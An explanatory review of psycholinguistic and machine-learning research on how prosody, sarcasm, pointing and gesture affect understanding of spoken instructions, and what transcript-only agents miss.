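A user who says "Delete the old logs and backups" could pause to show whether "old" applies to the backups. Whether people do this depends on what they can see. Snedeker and Trueswell (2003) tested this in *Using prosody to avoid ambiguity* with toys and the instruction "Tap the frog with the flower".

A speaker and a listener sat on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of toys. Each set had two frogs, one of them holding a small flower, and a separate large flower. The experimenter showed the speaker one of two actions, which the listener couldn't see. The experimenter either tapped the empty-handed frog with the large flower or used a hand to tap the frog holding the small flower. The speaker then said the sentence from memory, and the listener tried to copy the action without asking any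 questions.

An instruction such as "Tap the frog with the flower" can mean using the flower to tap the frog or tapping the frog that has the flower. Across 32 pairs of speakers and listeners, listeners used an object such as the flower as the tool 66% of the time when the speaker had seen that action, and 24% of the time when the speaker had seen the other. They were right in about 70% of cases. Speakers helped them by pausing in different places. They paused after "frog" on 68% of trials when the flower was the tool, and tended to pause after "tap" when it identified the frog.

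In a second experiment, Snedeker and Trueswell removed the toy that made the other reading possible from the speaker's set only. The speaker had either only one frog or no large flower, while the listener still had both frogs and the large flower. Both people believed their sets were identical. Listeners used the flower as a tool 41% of the time when the speaker meant them to and 34% of the time when the speaker didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Speakers had largely stopped marking which reading they meant, because their own toys allowed only one.

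Another possible explanation was that speakers in the first experiment, who conveyed both meanings in turn, were emphasising the contrast with earlier trials. Each speaker in the second experiment conveyed only one meaning. Snedeker and Trueswell checked this by looking at the first ambiguous instruction in each session, before any such contrast could arise. Listeners got it right 69% of the time in the first experiment and 41% in the second, so the difference was there from the start.

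It also wasn't enough for speakers to know that the sentence was ambiguous. In the second experiment, some of those who meant "the frog that has the flower" noticed that their words had another meaning, but their listeners did no better than those of speakers who hadn't noticed. Listeners' success seems to depend on whether the speaker can see a real choice between two actions.

Pauses were rare but fairly reliable. In the first experiment, speakers paused for at least a fifth of a second after "frog" (or the equivalent word) on 30% of trials, and 96% of those pauses correctly indicated that the flower was the tool. In the second, they paused on only 4% of trials, and 76% of those pauses were correct. An agent should treat a clear pause as evidence of what the user means. But if the user may not have seen a second option, the agent can conclude almost nothing from the lack of a pause.

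People use these cues quickly. In a third experiment, which used eye tracking, the speaker's timing affected which frog listeners looked at within half a second of the start of the word "frog", before they had heard "with the flower".

Researchers disagree about how selective speakers are. Schafer and colleagues had people play a board game and found that they marked such distinctions even when the game ruled out one of the readings. Snedeker and Trueswell object that the players had memorised "the square with the triangle" as the name of a piece, and that the sentences had 16 or 17 syllables, which are hard to say without pausing. Their own sentences had six to nine syllables, close to their estimate of 8.6 for an average utterance in casual conversation. Short commands to an agent are probably more like theirs.

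The second experiment resembles a common situation with agents. A user may be looking at a window that shows one set of backups while the agent has access to three. Because the user sees only one set, they have no reason to speak carefully, and the agent would have to guess which set they meant even with a perfect recording.

### Stress on one word

In "Delete the OLD files", the stress implies a contrast with other files, perhaps ones the agent was about to delete. A transcript still includes the word "old", so the agent can pick the right files, but it misses the hint that it had misunderstood. The loss is greater in "Only send Priya the summary", where the stress shows whether the speaker is excluding other recipients or other documents.

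Snedeker and Trueswell's recordings show that untrained speakers use stress to guide a listener. In the first experiment, speakers put a pitch accent on "with" in 75% of the sentences where the flower was the tool and 15% of those where it identified the frog. When the speaker's toys allowed only one reading, the figures fell to 19% and 5%. So stress, like pausing, became less common when speakers saw no need for it. But listeners could also hear the pauses, so the experiment can't show how much the accent helped.

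The request experiments may also have missed cues from stress. Trott and colleagues suspect that speakers emphasise "can" when they are asking about someone's ability, but their main measurements covered the whole sentence, and they did not analyse stress on individual words. Neither team asked listeners to choose between, say, old files and new ones from stress alone, so their results don't show how often people catch such a contrast in ordinary speech.

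Of the misreadings considered here, the voice seems best able to prevent mistaking a question for a statement, if the listener knows how the speaker's accent uses rising pitch. Pauses can prevent errors of scope, but only if the speaker has noticed both possible meanings, and even then listeners got about three in ten wrong. The voice alone does very little to prevent people from misreading indirect requests. In the frog experiment, clearer wording worked much better than any tone of voice, and listeners made almost no mistakes when speakers said "Tap the frog that has the flower".

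## What does sarcasm show about the limits of a transcript?

A sarcastic remark should be harder to understand from a transcript than an indirect request, because its words suggest the wrong meaning. Yadavalli and colleagues found that the text of a single sitcom line gives almost no information about whether the line is sarcastic. However, people and agents usually have more than one line to interpret.

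Researchers usually call a remark ironic if the speaker means something other than its literal meaning, often the opposite. Sarcasm is irony that criticises someone or something. Many studies use the two terms interchangeably. The difference seldom matters to an agent, which has to avoid taking either literally.

### Is there a sarcastic tone of voice?

In *Is there an Ironic Tone of Voice?*, Bryant and Fox Tree (2005) tested whether sarcasm has one recognisable sound by comparing spontaneous ironic remarks from talk radio with ordinary ones from the same sources. They found only one acoustic difference, in how much the loudness varied, and only among the most clear-cut examples. They also filtered the recordings so that listeners could hear the melody but not the words. Listeners rated the most blatant sarcasm as more sarcastic than ordinary speech, but they also associated the same melodies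 with anger or curiosity. Bryant and Fox Tree concluded that the idea of an ironic tone of voice is "oversimplified and misguided". On this evidence, listeners can hear that someone isn't speaking normally without being able to tell why.

Cheang and Pell (2008), in *The sound of sarcasm*, found a more definite pattern in posed speech. Six English speakers recorded 576 utterances, split equally among sarcastic, humorous, sincere and neutral attitudes. The utterances were stock phrases such as "Yeah, right", plain sentences such as "She is a healthy lady", or combinations of the two. To get into the mood for sarcasm, speakers first read a prompt such as "That horrid woman smokes a pack a day". Sixteen listeners heard only the recordings and chose one of the four attitudes for each.

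Cheang and Pell then measured the recordings on which at least half of the listeners agreed. They classified each recording by the attitude listeners heard, even if the speaker had intended a different one, so their results describe speech that sounds sarcastic. Its average pitch was lower than that of speech that sounded humorous or sincere. In the stock phrases, for example, women averaged 194 Hz when they sounded sarcastic and 224 Hz when they sounded sincere. Speakers also slowed from about four syllables a second to fewer than three, but only in the stock phrases.

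Listeners agreed that 56 of the stock phrases and 44 of the combined utterances were sarcastic, but only 11 of the plain sentences, even though speakers had tried to sound sarcastic in 48 of the plain sentences. Listeners failed to agree on only 14 plain sentences, so they must have settled on some other attitude for at least 23 of the 48. They heard 106 plain sentences as sincere, more than twice as many as the speakers intended. So a speaker who is trying to sound sarcastic can easily fail if the listener has neither a stock phrase nor any context to go on.

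Cheang and Pell also describe an experiment by Rockwell in which listeners could pick out sarcasm from filtered speech if speakers had posed it, but not if it was spontaneous. Findings from actors, including most of the evidence about detectors, may therefore not apply to spontaneous sarcasm.

### Pitch and duration

The low pitch in Cheang and Pell's recordings isn't a consistent sign of sarcasm across languages, or even across studies of the same language, so a detector couldn't rely on it. Cheang and Pell (2009) recorded six Cantonese speakers for *Acoustic markers of sarcasm in Cantonese and English* and found that sarcasm had a higher average pitch. Lan and Mok (2025) recorded 18 Cantonese speakers for *Acoustic Cues in the Production and Perception of Cantonese Sarcasm* and found a lower one. Loudness also varies between studies. Lan and Mok cite one in which English speakers were quieter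 when sarcastic and another in which they were louder. Their own speakers used different combinations of cues, so a detector might need to learn each user's habits.

Slower speech accompanies sarcasm more consistently. Lan and Mok found it in Cantonese and cite studies that found it in English and Italian. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, measured 66 acoustic features in English sitcom clips and Chinese stand-up comedy, and the sarcastic clips lasted longer in both languages.

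However, sarcastic clips can last longer simply because they contain more words. In *MuSAG* (Scott, Züfle and Niehues, 2025), a German collection of satirical television, sarcastic statements average 9.6 seconds and the others 8.7. But the sarcastic ones average about 24 words and the others 21, so both groups are spoken at roughly 2.5 words a second. Chen and colleagues' clips also contain different sentences, so word count could explain some of their difference in duration too. Experiments in which speakers say the same sentence in several ways are better evidence. Even there, Cheang and Pell found the slowing only in phrases of two or three syllables, so duration, though a steadier cue than pitch, may not be a strong one for a whole instruction.

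### Tone against context

Labelling a remark as sarcastic only helps an agent if the agent then works out what the speaker wants. Deliens, Antoniou and colleagues (2017), in *Context, facial expression and prosody in irony processing*, distinguish these two abilities and point out that most experiments test only the labelling. They cite studies in which some patients with brain damage could identify a sarcastic tone but could not understand what the speaker meant.

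One exception is a shopping task that Kowatch and colleagues designed in 2013. A puppet looks at two foods, such as an apple and an orange, and says "I just love apples" in a sincere or an ironic voice. Participants have to put the food the puppet really wants into a cart. They chose correctly on fewer than 60% of the ironic trials, although guessing alone would be right half the time.

Deliens and colleagues built a similar task with videos in French. In one, a character remarks that George likes milk and really doesn't like tea for breakfast, then offers him a cup of green tea. George replies, "Yes, you know how much I like tea for breakfast!" The participant clicks on the drink George wants. An agent is in much the same position when its user "accepts" an offer, like the bank customer in Mangla's benchmark who says "sign me up for that".

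The researchers varied the available clues by cutting the remark about what George likes from some videos and having the actor speak in a monotone or keep a neutral face in others. When participants only had to categorise the expressions, they could tell ironic voices and faces from others, although the boundaries were somewhat fuzzy. When they had to choose the item the speaker wanted, voice and face were considerably less reliable than context. This was true even though the actors made the irony clear in their voices. Their ironic replies were about 4 decibels louder than the neutral ones, and the first word lasted nearly twice as long.

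Voice and face made people faster but somewhat less accurate. Some theorists think listeners always check a remark against the context, so an ironic tone is extra evidence that should make them more accurate and, if anything, slower. Deliens and colleagues think a striking tone lets listeners skip that check, which makes them faster but more often wrong. Their results favour the second view, but each combination of clues appeared in only two ironic videos, so the peculiarities of a single video could affect the comparison.

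An agent that works from text often has the context too. George's transcript includes the remark that he doesn't like tea, so a model that reads it has the same reason as a human to doubt his "yes". A transcript is most misleading when nobody has stated the relevant background.

Speakers also signal sarcasm with their faces. In *Paraverbal Expression of Verbal Irony*, 104 people said the same sentence, sometimes ironically and sometimes not. Judges told the two apart better when they only saw the speaker's face than when they only heard the voice, and best with both. An agent that receives audio but no video would still miss some of the cues.

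### Collections of comedy clips

Most tests of sarcasm detectors use television. Gao, Nayak and Coler (2025), in *Spoken in jest, detected in earnest*, reviewed 40 studies of sarcasm recognition in speech and found that publications picked up after the release of MUStARD in 2019. MUStARD is a set of English sitcom clips with text, audio and video, 3.7 hours long. Its 2022 successor, MUStARD++, adds clips from another collection and labels them by type of sarcasm and by emotion. It has 1,202 clips, about half of them sarcastic. The sarcasm is acted, though Gao and colleagues consider television more natural than studio recordings because the actors are playing out real-life scenes.

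MuSAG, the German collection, is much smaller, with 214 statements that last 33 minutes in total. It is valuable because Scott and colleagues had people judge each statement from the transcript alone, the audio alone and the silent video alone. No annotator judged the same statement in more than one form. Other annotators watched the full clip with sound, and their majority vote determined the correct label.

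Scores in this field are usually F1 scores. A detector's precision is the share of its "sarcastic" verdicts that are right, and its recall is the share of the sarcastic clips that it catches. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Scott and colleagues calculate this once for the sarcastic clips and once for the others, and average the two. The table gives their results for the 155 statements on which all three annotators of the full clip agreed. For each kind of input, it compares people with the model that did best on the whole collection.

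| Input | People (F1, %) | Best model (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 86.1 | 87.8 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Audio | 87.9 | 66.8 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Silent video | 68.6 | 59.1 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Audio and video | 100 by definition | 79.6 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Scott and colleagues emphasise that people get the most from audio and models get the most from text. The claim about models is clear, since Gemini did 21 points worse than people when both had only the audio. The claim about people is shaky, because those who read the transcript scored less than two points below those who listened, or about three statements in 155. The comparison also favours the listeners, because the correct labels came from people who had heard the clips. Better evidence that hearing the voice helps is that listeners agreed with one another more than readers did. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by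 chance and 1 is complete agreement, listeners scored 0.68 and readers 0.53.

The weak results for video are compatible with the study in which faces revealed more than voices. Everyone in that study said the same sentence, so the words couldn't help the people who listened. In MuSAG, the audio includes the words, while the silent video has neither words nor voice.

### Why transcripts were enough for satire

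Qwen3-8B, a fairly small text model, did as well as human readers on MuSAG without training on the task. The text classifiers in Yadavalli and colleagues' study were trained, but learned almost nothing from sitcom lines. The material probably explains much of the difference.

Satirists write sentences for an audience to understand, so they often include the necessary background in the sentence itself. One sarcastic statement in MuSAG asks what "as a rule" means, then suggests "Always? Sometimes?" and "Only when the sun is in conjunction with Jupiter?" The sarcasm is clear from the text alone. Scott and colleagues also chose statements that looked either likely to be sarcastic or clearly not. A sitcom line, however, can be as short as "You had no relationship!!", and the clues to whether it is sarcastic are in the plot.

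Model size and knowledge matter too, since Yadavalli and colleagues used GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B is six years newer. But sitcom lines are still hard for newer models. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave MUStARD++ transcripts to LLaMA 3, a text model about the same size as Qwen3-8B. It scored 51%, and 58% after training on 841 examples. Qwen2-Audio, which can process audio, went from 53% to 67% with the same training. The two models differ in other ways, so not all of that gap is due to the sound. Still, the results suggest that models need training to use the information about sarcasm in a recording.

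Adding more of the show made the results on MuSAG much worse. When Scott and colleagues included up to 15 seconds of the surrounding programme, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% on the full collection to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. They suspect that the models lost track of which sentence they had to judge, even though the prompt identified it. In one case, three of the four models they tested misjudged a sincere sentence because the one before it sounded sarcastic. A longer transcript therefore doesn't guarantee a better reading, but this probably doesn't mean that context is useless to an agent, which has to reply to the latest thing its user said rather than pick one sentence out of a monologue.

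### What adding audio does to the errors

Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 82% to 87% on the full MuSAG collection when it received the audio along with the transcript. Two studies that counted the errors in each direction found less encouraging evidence for giving agents the audio.

Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech LLM that also accepts video, the same clips with and without audio. On 181 English clips, adding the audio corrected 24 errors and introduced 13. On 406 Chinese stand-up clips, it corrected 34 and introduced 43. All 77 changes on the Chinese clips were from "not sarcastic" to "sarcastic", as were 34 of the 37 on the English clips. This would happen if the audio mostly made the model more likely to answer "sarcastic", whether or not the clip was. Li and colleagues found no significant change in the total number of errors, but on the Chinese clips the model missed significantly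 less sarcasm and produced significantly more false positives.

Chen and colleagues looked into what the models were responding to. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni and the larger Qwen3-Omni, again on MUStARD++ and the Chinese stand-up clips, without training either model for the task. Each model judged the clips under five conditions:

- the transcript alone
- the full speech alone
- filtered speech alone
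- the transcript with the full speech
- the transcript with the filtered speech

The filter removed all sound above 300 Hz, leaving pitch, loudness and rhythm but almost no recognisable words. To check this, the researchers ran a speech recogniser on the English clips. It got 91% of the characters wrong after filtering, compared with 9% before. They also removed audience laughter and background noise from all the recordings. The models generally scored lower on these cleaned recordings than on the originals, mainly because they missed more sarcasm. The laughter may have helped them detect it, although cleaning could also have damaged the speech.

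Filtered speech alone did not help the models detect sarcasm. Qwen3-Omni hardly ever answered "sarcastic" and scored 22% in English and 14% in Chinese. Adding the full speech to the transcript gave the best or joint-best average in every case, 1.0 to 6.8 points above the transcript alone.

Those gains are less reliable than they look, because Chen and colleagues calculate F1 for the sarcastic clips only. When half of the clips are sarcastic, a program that answers "sarcastic" every time has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 67%. A model can therefore raise a mediocre score by answering "sarcastic" more often. This seems to explain part of the gains. With audio added, Qwen3-Omni's false positives in English rose by 9.8 per hundred clips while its misses fell by 7.5, so it made about two more errors per hundred, yet its average F1 rose by 2.7 points. In Chinese, it made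 about one fewer error per hundred.

The English averages also obscure differences within the data. Chen and colleagues divided MUStARD++ into three portions, one of which contains 841 of the 1,202 clips. On that portion, adding the full speech lowered F1 for both models, from 67.2% to 65.5% for Qwen3-Omni and from 63.2% to 60.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On the largest portion of the Chinese data, F1 still rose by about four and six points.

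(Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that audio did not improve the detection of real sarcasm. Their own detailed results show that Qwen3-Omni missed fewer sarcastic clips with it, as Li and colleagues found for Qwen2.5-Omni.)

### Changing only pitch and pauses

To find what triggered the false positives, Chen and colleagues compared sincere clips that the models had wrongly called sarcastic with sincere clips they had judged correctly. The wrongly flagged clips had higher pitch and more, or more irregular, pauses, though the differences were small, particularly in English. Real sarcasm in the clips had different cues. In MUStARD++, sarcastic clips are on average lower in pitch than sincere ones and have louder peaks. In the Chinese clips, sarcasm goes with a more varied melody and more time spent pausing overall. Acoustically, the false positives resembled ordinary sincere speech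 much more closely than real sarcasm. The models seem to have been reacting to a stereotype of expressive speech.

To test this, the researchers altered sincere clips that the models had been getting right. They kept the words the same but raised the pitch by 8.8% (about one and a half semitones). They also stretched the pauses in the English clips by about half, and lengthened some of the pauses in the Chinese clips to make them more irregular. The models now called between 34% and 61% of the English clips sarcastic, and between 19% and 41% of the Chinese ones, depending on the model and the condition.

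Qwen3-Omni reached the highest figure, 60.5%, on a set of 95 English clips when it received the transcript with filtered audio. The results with full speech are more relevant because no real product would send an agent muffled speech, and Qwen3-Omni's were lower in both languages. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the sound gives the model something to judge the pitch against.

The experiment is hard to interpret, partly because of how the clips were chosen. The models had judged all of them correctly, so the false positive rate started at zero and could only rise. Some of the clips were presumably borderline, and almost any alteration might have changed the models' judgments of them. Chen and colleagues did try the opposite change on clips that the models had been getting wrong, and it corrected between 30% and 56% of those judgments, but there the number of errors could only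 fall. A comparison with an unrelated alteration, such as a lower pitch, would have helped to separate the effect of these particular cues from the effect of altering the clips at all.

Chen and colleagues' experiment also had no human listeners, who might have found some of the altered clips sarcastic too. *Creating the Sound of Sarcasm* describes a procedure that makes sincere recordings sound sarcastic to listeners by changing pitch, pace and loudness. If the altered clips had that effect on people, the models' answers would be less of a mistake, because they would resemble what people hear.

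Chen and colleagues repeated the tests on Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Adding full speech to the transcript raised its false-positive rate by 13.2 percentage points in English and 4.6 in Chinese. The altered clips, which the researchers had designed around the other models' errors, changed Gemini's answers less often, in 5% to 17% of cases. Alterations based on Gemini's own errors changed its answers more often, by up to 21 percentage points. So the tendency isn't confined to one family of models, but its strength and the exact cues vary.

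It is less clear how the words and the sound combine to produce these errors. Qwen3-Omni writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on the sincere line "You had no relationship!!" it described a playful tone that contradicted serious words. Chen and colleagues think this suggests that models look for a mismatch between text and voice, and they report that adding a transcript to the audio increased false positives. Li and colleagues tested one of the same models on the same two collections and found that adding the transcript removed more false positives than it created. The two teams prepared the audio and worded the prompts differently, which may be enough to explain the conflicting results.

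### When sarcasm is rare

About half of the clips in all these collections are sarcastic. Sarcasm is surely much rarer in instructions to an agent, which makes a detector's flags less trustworthy. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 instructions are sarcastic, and a detector catches 8 of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the other 990, which is 99. Only 8 of its 107 flags, or about 7.5%, are correct.

If b is the share of instructions that are sarcastic, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sincere instructions that it wrongly flags, then

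share of flags that are right = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

The same detector would look good on a benchmark. Given 100 sarcastic clips and 100 sincere ones, it would flag 80 of the sarcastic clips and 10 of the sincere ones, so 89% of its flags would be right and its F1 would be 84%. With real instructions, it still catches sarcasm and misflags sincerity at the same rates, but b, the share of inputs that are sarcastic, is 0.01 instead of 0.5.

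An agent without a detector would take all 1,000 instructions literally and misread 10. If it used the detector and refused every flagged instruction, it would make 101 errors by refusing 99 sincere instructions and missing 2 sarcastic ones. If it asked the user about each flag, it would ask 107 questions to prevent 8 errors, or about 13 questions per error. Asking that often might be reasonable before emptying a bank account but excessive before skipping a song. For at least half of the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of sincere instructions.

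The invented 10% false-alarm rate is lower than untrained models have managed on comedy. In Li and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Omni with transcript and audio caught 149 of the 187 sarcastic Chinese clips, about 80%, as the invented detector does. But it also flagged 140 of the 219 sincere ones, or 64%. At that rate, the 1,000 instructions would produce 8 correct flags and more than 600 false ones. The false-alarm rate for instructions is probably much lower, because "Archive the March invoices" is easier to recognise as sincere than a sincere line in a stand-up routine, but we can't tell from comedy clips how much lower.

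### From sitcoms to "Great, just delete everything then"

Suppose an agent has twice moved the wrong files, and its user says "Great, just delete everything then". A person in the room would hear the exasperation and leave the files alone. But if the agent had just reported that every file in the folder was a duplicate, the user might say the same words and mean them.

The text is enough to tell these two situations apart if it includes the conversation so far. That agrees with Deliens and colleagues' finding that context is a better guide than tone. The voice matters more when the text leaves the history unclear, for example when the user saw the agent's mistake on the screen but never mentioned it.

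The models' tendency to mistake expressive speech for sarcasm is likely to carry over to spoken instructions, because it doesn't depend on a script. People giving instructions often pause to think, and their pitch rises when they are excited or alarmed. If a speech LLM treats these as signs of sarcasm, it will needlessly question sincere instructions, perhaps more often when the user speaks in a lively way or pauses a lot in a second language. None of these experiments tested whether this happens.

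The acoustic details are much less likely to transfer. Chen and colleagues warn that their acoustic profiles, which come from television, may not fit everyday speech. They know of no comparable collection of recorded natural conversation labeled for sarcasm.

If an agent correctly detects the sarcasm in "Great, just delete everything then," it has a reason not to delete the files, but it still doesn't know what the user wants instead. The user may want it to delete nothing, to undo its last two moves, or to stop and listen. In the tea experiment, a sarcastic "yes" left one other drink to choose, but this remark has no such obvious opposite. Gao and colleagues make the general point that sarcasm doesn't always simply reverse a meaning.

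The shopping and breakfast experiments come closest to testing sarcastic instructions on people, because they score what the listener does. Mangla's benchmark does something similar for agents, but its voices are mostly synthetic and may not sound sarcastic the way a person's would. A more convincing test would use recordings of ordinary users saying the same instruction sincerely and sarcastically, and would provide the preceding conversation in only some trials. It would also include enough sincere instructions to measure how often the agent mistakes them for sarcasm.

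## What is lost when pointing and the shared scene are missing?

When a speaker points and says "Put this there", only the gesture shows what to move and where. An agent that can't see the gesture has no default interpretation to use. By contrast, an agent that can't hear sarcasm can still take its instructions literally and will usually be right, because people mean most instructions sincerely.

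Suppose a table holds eight objects and has five places to put them, all equally likely. If the speaker identifies the object and the place only by pointing, the transcript leaves 40 possible instructions, or log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits of uncertainty. If one instruction in twenty is sarcastic, the uncertainty about whether a given instruction is sarcastic is only 0.29 bits. An agent that assumes every instruction is sincere will be right 95% of the time, but one that picks an object and a place at random will be right 2.5% of the time.

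The conversation can narrow down what "this" or "that" means, since these words often refer to something the speaker has just mentioned. But it can also suggest the wrong object. For example, if a user has been discussing one file and then points at another, the agent has little reason to ask which one they mean.

Speakers often don't say in words what they are showing with their hands. *Reference-Based Manipulation* (2026), a paper on how people combine speech and gesture to refer to things in space, cites research by Oviatt in which the two mostly complemented each other instead of repeating the same information. People tended to convey spatial information through gesture and information about relations through speech. A transcript of such an instruction would lack much of the spatial information.

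### Building Lego behind a barrier

Clark and Krych measured what happens when the person giving instructions can't see the other person's work. One student, the director, had a finished model made of six to eight large Lego blocks. Another, the builder, had loose blocks and had to copy the model exactly from the director's instructions. The models didn't look like anything familiar, so the director couldn't just say "build a bridge".

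In fourteen pairs, the director could see the builder's blocks, and in another fourteen, a low barrier blocked the view. Each pair built ten models and could talk freely. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on audiotape, and ten builders later worked from the tapes, which they could pause and rewind.

| | Blocks visible | Blocks hidden | Audiotape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building time per model | 90 s | 194 s | 245 s |
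| Models with a mistake | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Words spoken per model | 213 | 450 | – |
| Turns with "this", "there", "like that" etc. | 31% | 11% | – |

Hiding the blocks more than doubled the building time but hardly affected accuracy, because pairs made up for it by talking more. They got 5 of 140 models wrong with the blocks visible and 7 of 140 wrong with the blocks hidden. *Coordinating Hands, Eyes, and Voice* (Krych and Clark, 1997), an early report on the experiment, gives the average times for each block. When the director could see the block, placing it took 10 seconds and checking its position took another 1 second. When the director could not see it, placing took 17 seconds and checking took another 5. Whether the two people could see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

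The tape took away both the director's view of the blocks and the builder's chance to ask questions. Hiding the blocks took away only the director's view, so comparing the two conditions shows the effect of losing feedback. The share of models with mistakes rose from 5% with hidden blocks to 39% with the tape. Most of the harm to accuracy therefore came from losing the conversation.

The recorded instructions themselves seem to have been at fault. The builder with the worst tape got all ten models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same tape to someone else, he got nine wrong. Feedback may also explain part of the gap. After each model, the experimenter showed the pairs who could talk any mistakes they had made, so their directors could learn from them, whereas the directors on tape had finished recording before anyone built anything.

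An agent that acts on a transcript without replying is like a builder working from taped instructions. An agent that can ask questions is more like a builder behind the barrier, who was slow but accurate. But the directors in that condition knew about the barrier and chose their words accordingly. In the transcripts of eight pairs with hidden blocks, "here" and "there" each occurred only seven times as pointing words, and people used "this" and "that" for things they had just mentioned. A user who believes the agent can see the same screen has no reason to choose words so carefully.

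### Gestures by the person following instructions

When the blocks were visible, much of the useful gesturing came from the builders. Clark and Krych studied 16 video clips and counted 332 times that a builder's hands moved somewhere and then stopped. In 40% of them, the builder was holding a block just above where they thought it should go, in effect asking whether that was the right place. In another 21%, the builder held up a block to ask whether it was the right one. Pointing at a block or touching it accounted for less than 2%, so a vision system that detected only an outstretched index finger would have missed nearly all of these gestures.

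Directors usually answered within a second, often by breaking off mid-sentence. One builder held a block over four places in about four seconds, and the director rejected the first three before saying "yes those two". Because the director could see the block, they could catch a misunderstanding before the builder put it in the wrong place.

An agent that cannot see its user can still give the user a chance to correct a misreading. If it highlights the file it is about to delete, the user can see which file it took "that one" to mean. The agent still has to decide whether to wait for an answer, based on how much harm a mistake would do.

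### Pointing that turns a remark into a request

Pointing can also show what the speaker wants done. Kelly, Barr and colleagues (1999), in *Offering a Hand to Pragmatic Understanding*, showed students twelve short videos that each ended with a hint. In one, Adam is on his bicycle and tells Bill, who is on foot, to go and get the burgers he forgot. Bill replies, "But the store is clear across town!" In one version Bill keeps his hands at his sides, and in another he points at the bicycle.

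The students wrote down how they thought Adam would respond. An answer counted as correct only if it showed they understood the specific request, in this case to lend Bill the bike. In the first experiment, 16 students understood 42% of the requests without pointing and 71% with it. In the second, 18 students understood 55% without pointing and 72% with it. When they saw the pointing with the sound off, they understood 42%.

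These differences of 29 and 17 percentage points are larger than the effect of tone in Trott and colleagues' experiment, where listeners heard a request only 10 points more often when the speaker meant one. The two studies measured different things, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But it makes sense that pointing would help more, because tone might suggest that Bill wants something but can't show that he wants the bicycle. Kelly, in *Broadening the units of analysis in communication*, found that pointing also helped children aged three to five understand a mother's indirect requests.

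All twelve of the students' videos ended with a request, so the experiments can't show how often people mistake other gestures for requests. Someone who says "The flies are out" and points at an open door may only be explaining where the flies came from. An agent that treated every such gesture as a request would sometimes close a door that the person wanted open.

### How words and gestures combine

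In the second experiment, words and pointing seem at first to contribute separately. Students missed the request 45% of the time with only the words and 58% of the time with only the gesture. If the two worked independently, students who had both would miss it only when both failed, or 0.45 × 0.58 = 26% of the time. They actually missed it about 28% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues then tested this idea more directly and rejected it. They asked 15 other students to name the object the actor was pointing at. The students were right 67% of the time with the sound off and 91% with it on, even though the actor never mentioned the object. A finger aimed at a bicycle is also aimed at the pavement behind it, and a remark about a distant shop makes the bicycle the more likely target. If an agent's vision software picks a target before it has the user's words, it lacks the same information as the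 students who watched with the sound off.

Gestures can also add content that listeners later remember as speech. In a fourth experiment, a woman said "My brother went to the gym", sometimes while miming a basketball shot. Kelly and colleagues asked 15 people to write down her exact words. For sentences with a gesture, 23% of the answers included information that came only from her hands, such as that her brother had gone to play basketball. No answers included such added information for sentences without a gesture. In interviews afterwards, people rarely remembered getting the information from a gesture. Someone who was in the room could therefore insist that the speaker said something that isn't in the transcript.

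### Gestures that show a shape or size

A user who says "Make the margin about this wide" while holding two fingers apart shows the width with the gesture, but the transcript doesn't record it. Gestures like this, which depict something, are harder to study than pointing because researchers can't trace a line from the hand to an object.

*I see what you mean* (Ghaleb, Khaertdinov and colleagues, 2025) used videos of 19 Dutch conversations in which people described 16 odd-looking objects with no ordinary names. One speaker, for example, says there is a circle on the front and makes a circle with their hands. The researchers reduced the gestures to the positions of 27 joints in the upper body and hands, and trained a model to work out which of 70 object parts a speaker meant.

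The model was right 19% of the time from the gesture alone, 24% from the accompanying words alone, and 31% from both, compared with 1.4% for guessing. Adding the gesture to the words therefore raised accuracy by seven percentage points.

All three scores are low, partly because the task was hard and the model had no picture of the objects and only the words spoken within about a second of the middle of each gesture. A text model given the whole conversation would probably do better than 24%, and the gesture might then add less. The conversation can also make gestures easier to interpret. The model did better when Ghaleb and colleagues trained it on earlier rounds of the same conversation, apparently because people describing the same thing again tend to repeat their gestures.

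*Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (2026) reports that gestures helped a similar model most where it was least certain what the transcript referred to. As with voice, a small average gain can therefore include much larger gains for a few unclear phrases.

### What vision models make of a pointing finger

An agent in smart glasses can receive pictures as well as words. Researchers call these pictures egocentric because they show the scene from the wearer's viewpoint. In 2026, three teams published tests of whether vision models can tell what the wearer is pointing at.

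Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, created EgoPoint-Bench, which has 10,567 questions about simulated scenes and 1,162 about real ones. Eight volunteers wearing smart glasses collected the real scenes in shops, homes, streets and zoos. The questions refer to the object at three levels of wording:

- a description of the gesture, such as "the object I am pointing at"
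- a vague location, such as "that thing over there"
- a bare pronoun, such as "this"

The table gives overall scores for both kinds of scene and, where reported, scores for each wording in the real scenes. All figures are percentages.

| | Simulated | Real | "The object I am pointing at" | "That thing over there" | "This" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8 | 96.0 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4 | 72.0 | 72.6 | 65.2 | 72.8 |
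| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.2 | 71.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 54.8 | 66.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57.7 | 60.6 | 59.3 | 54.4 | 64.4 |
| Random answers | 31.1 | 28.9 | – | – | – |

Even the best model made mistakes on 28% of the real questions, compared with 4% for people. These models all predate May 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Surprisingly, the models did no better with "the object I am pointing at" than with "this", even though the longer phrase directs attention to the hand. This suggests that they often have trouble following the line of the finger, even when told that it matters. However, the comparison is imperfect. In the simulated part, each object in each scene appears only once, so the three wordings were tested on different pictures, some of which may be harder than others.

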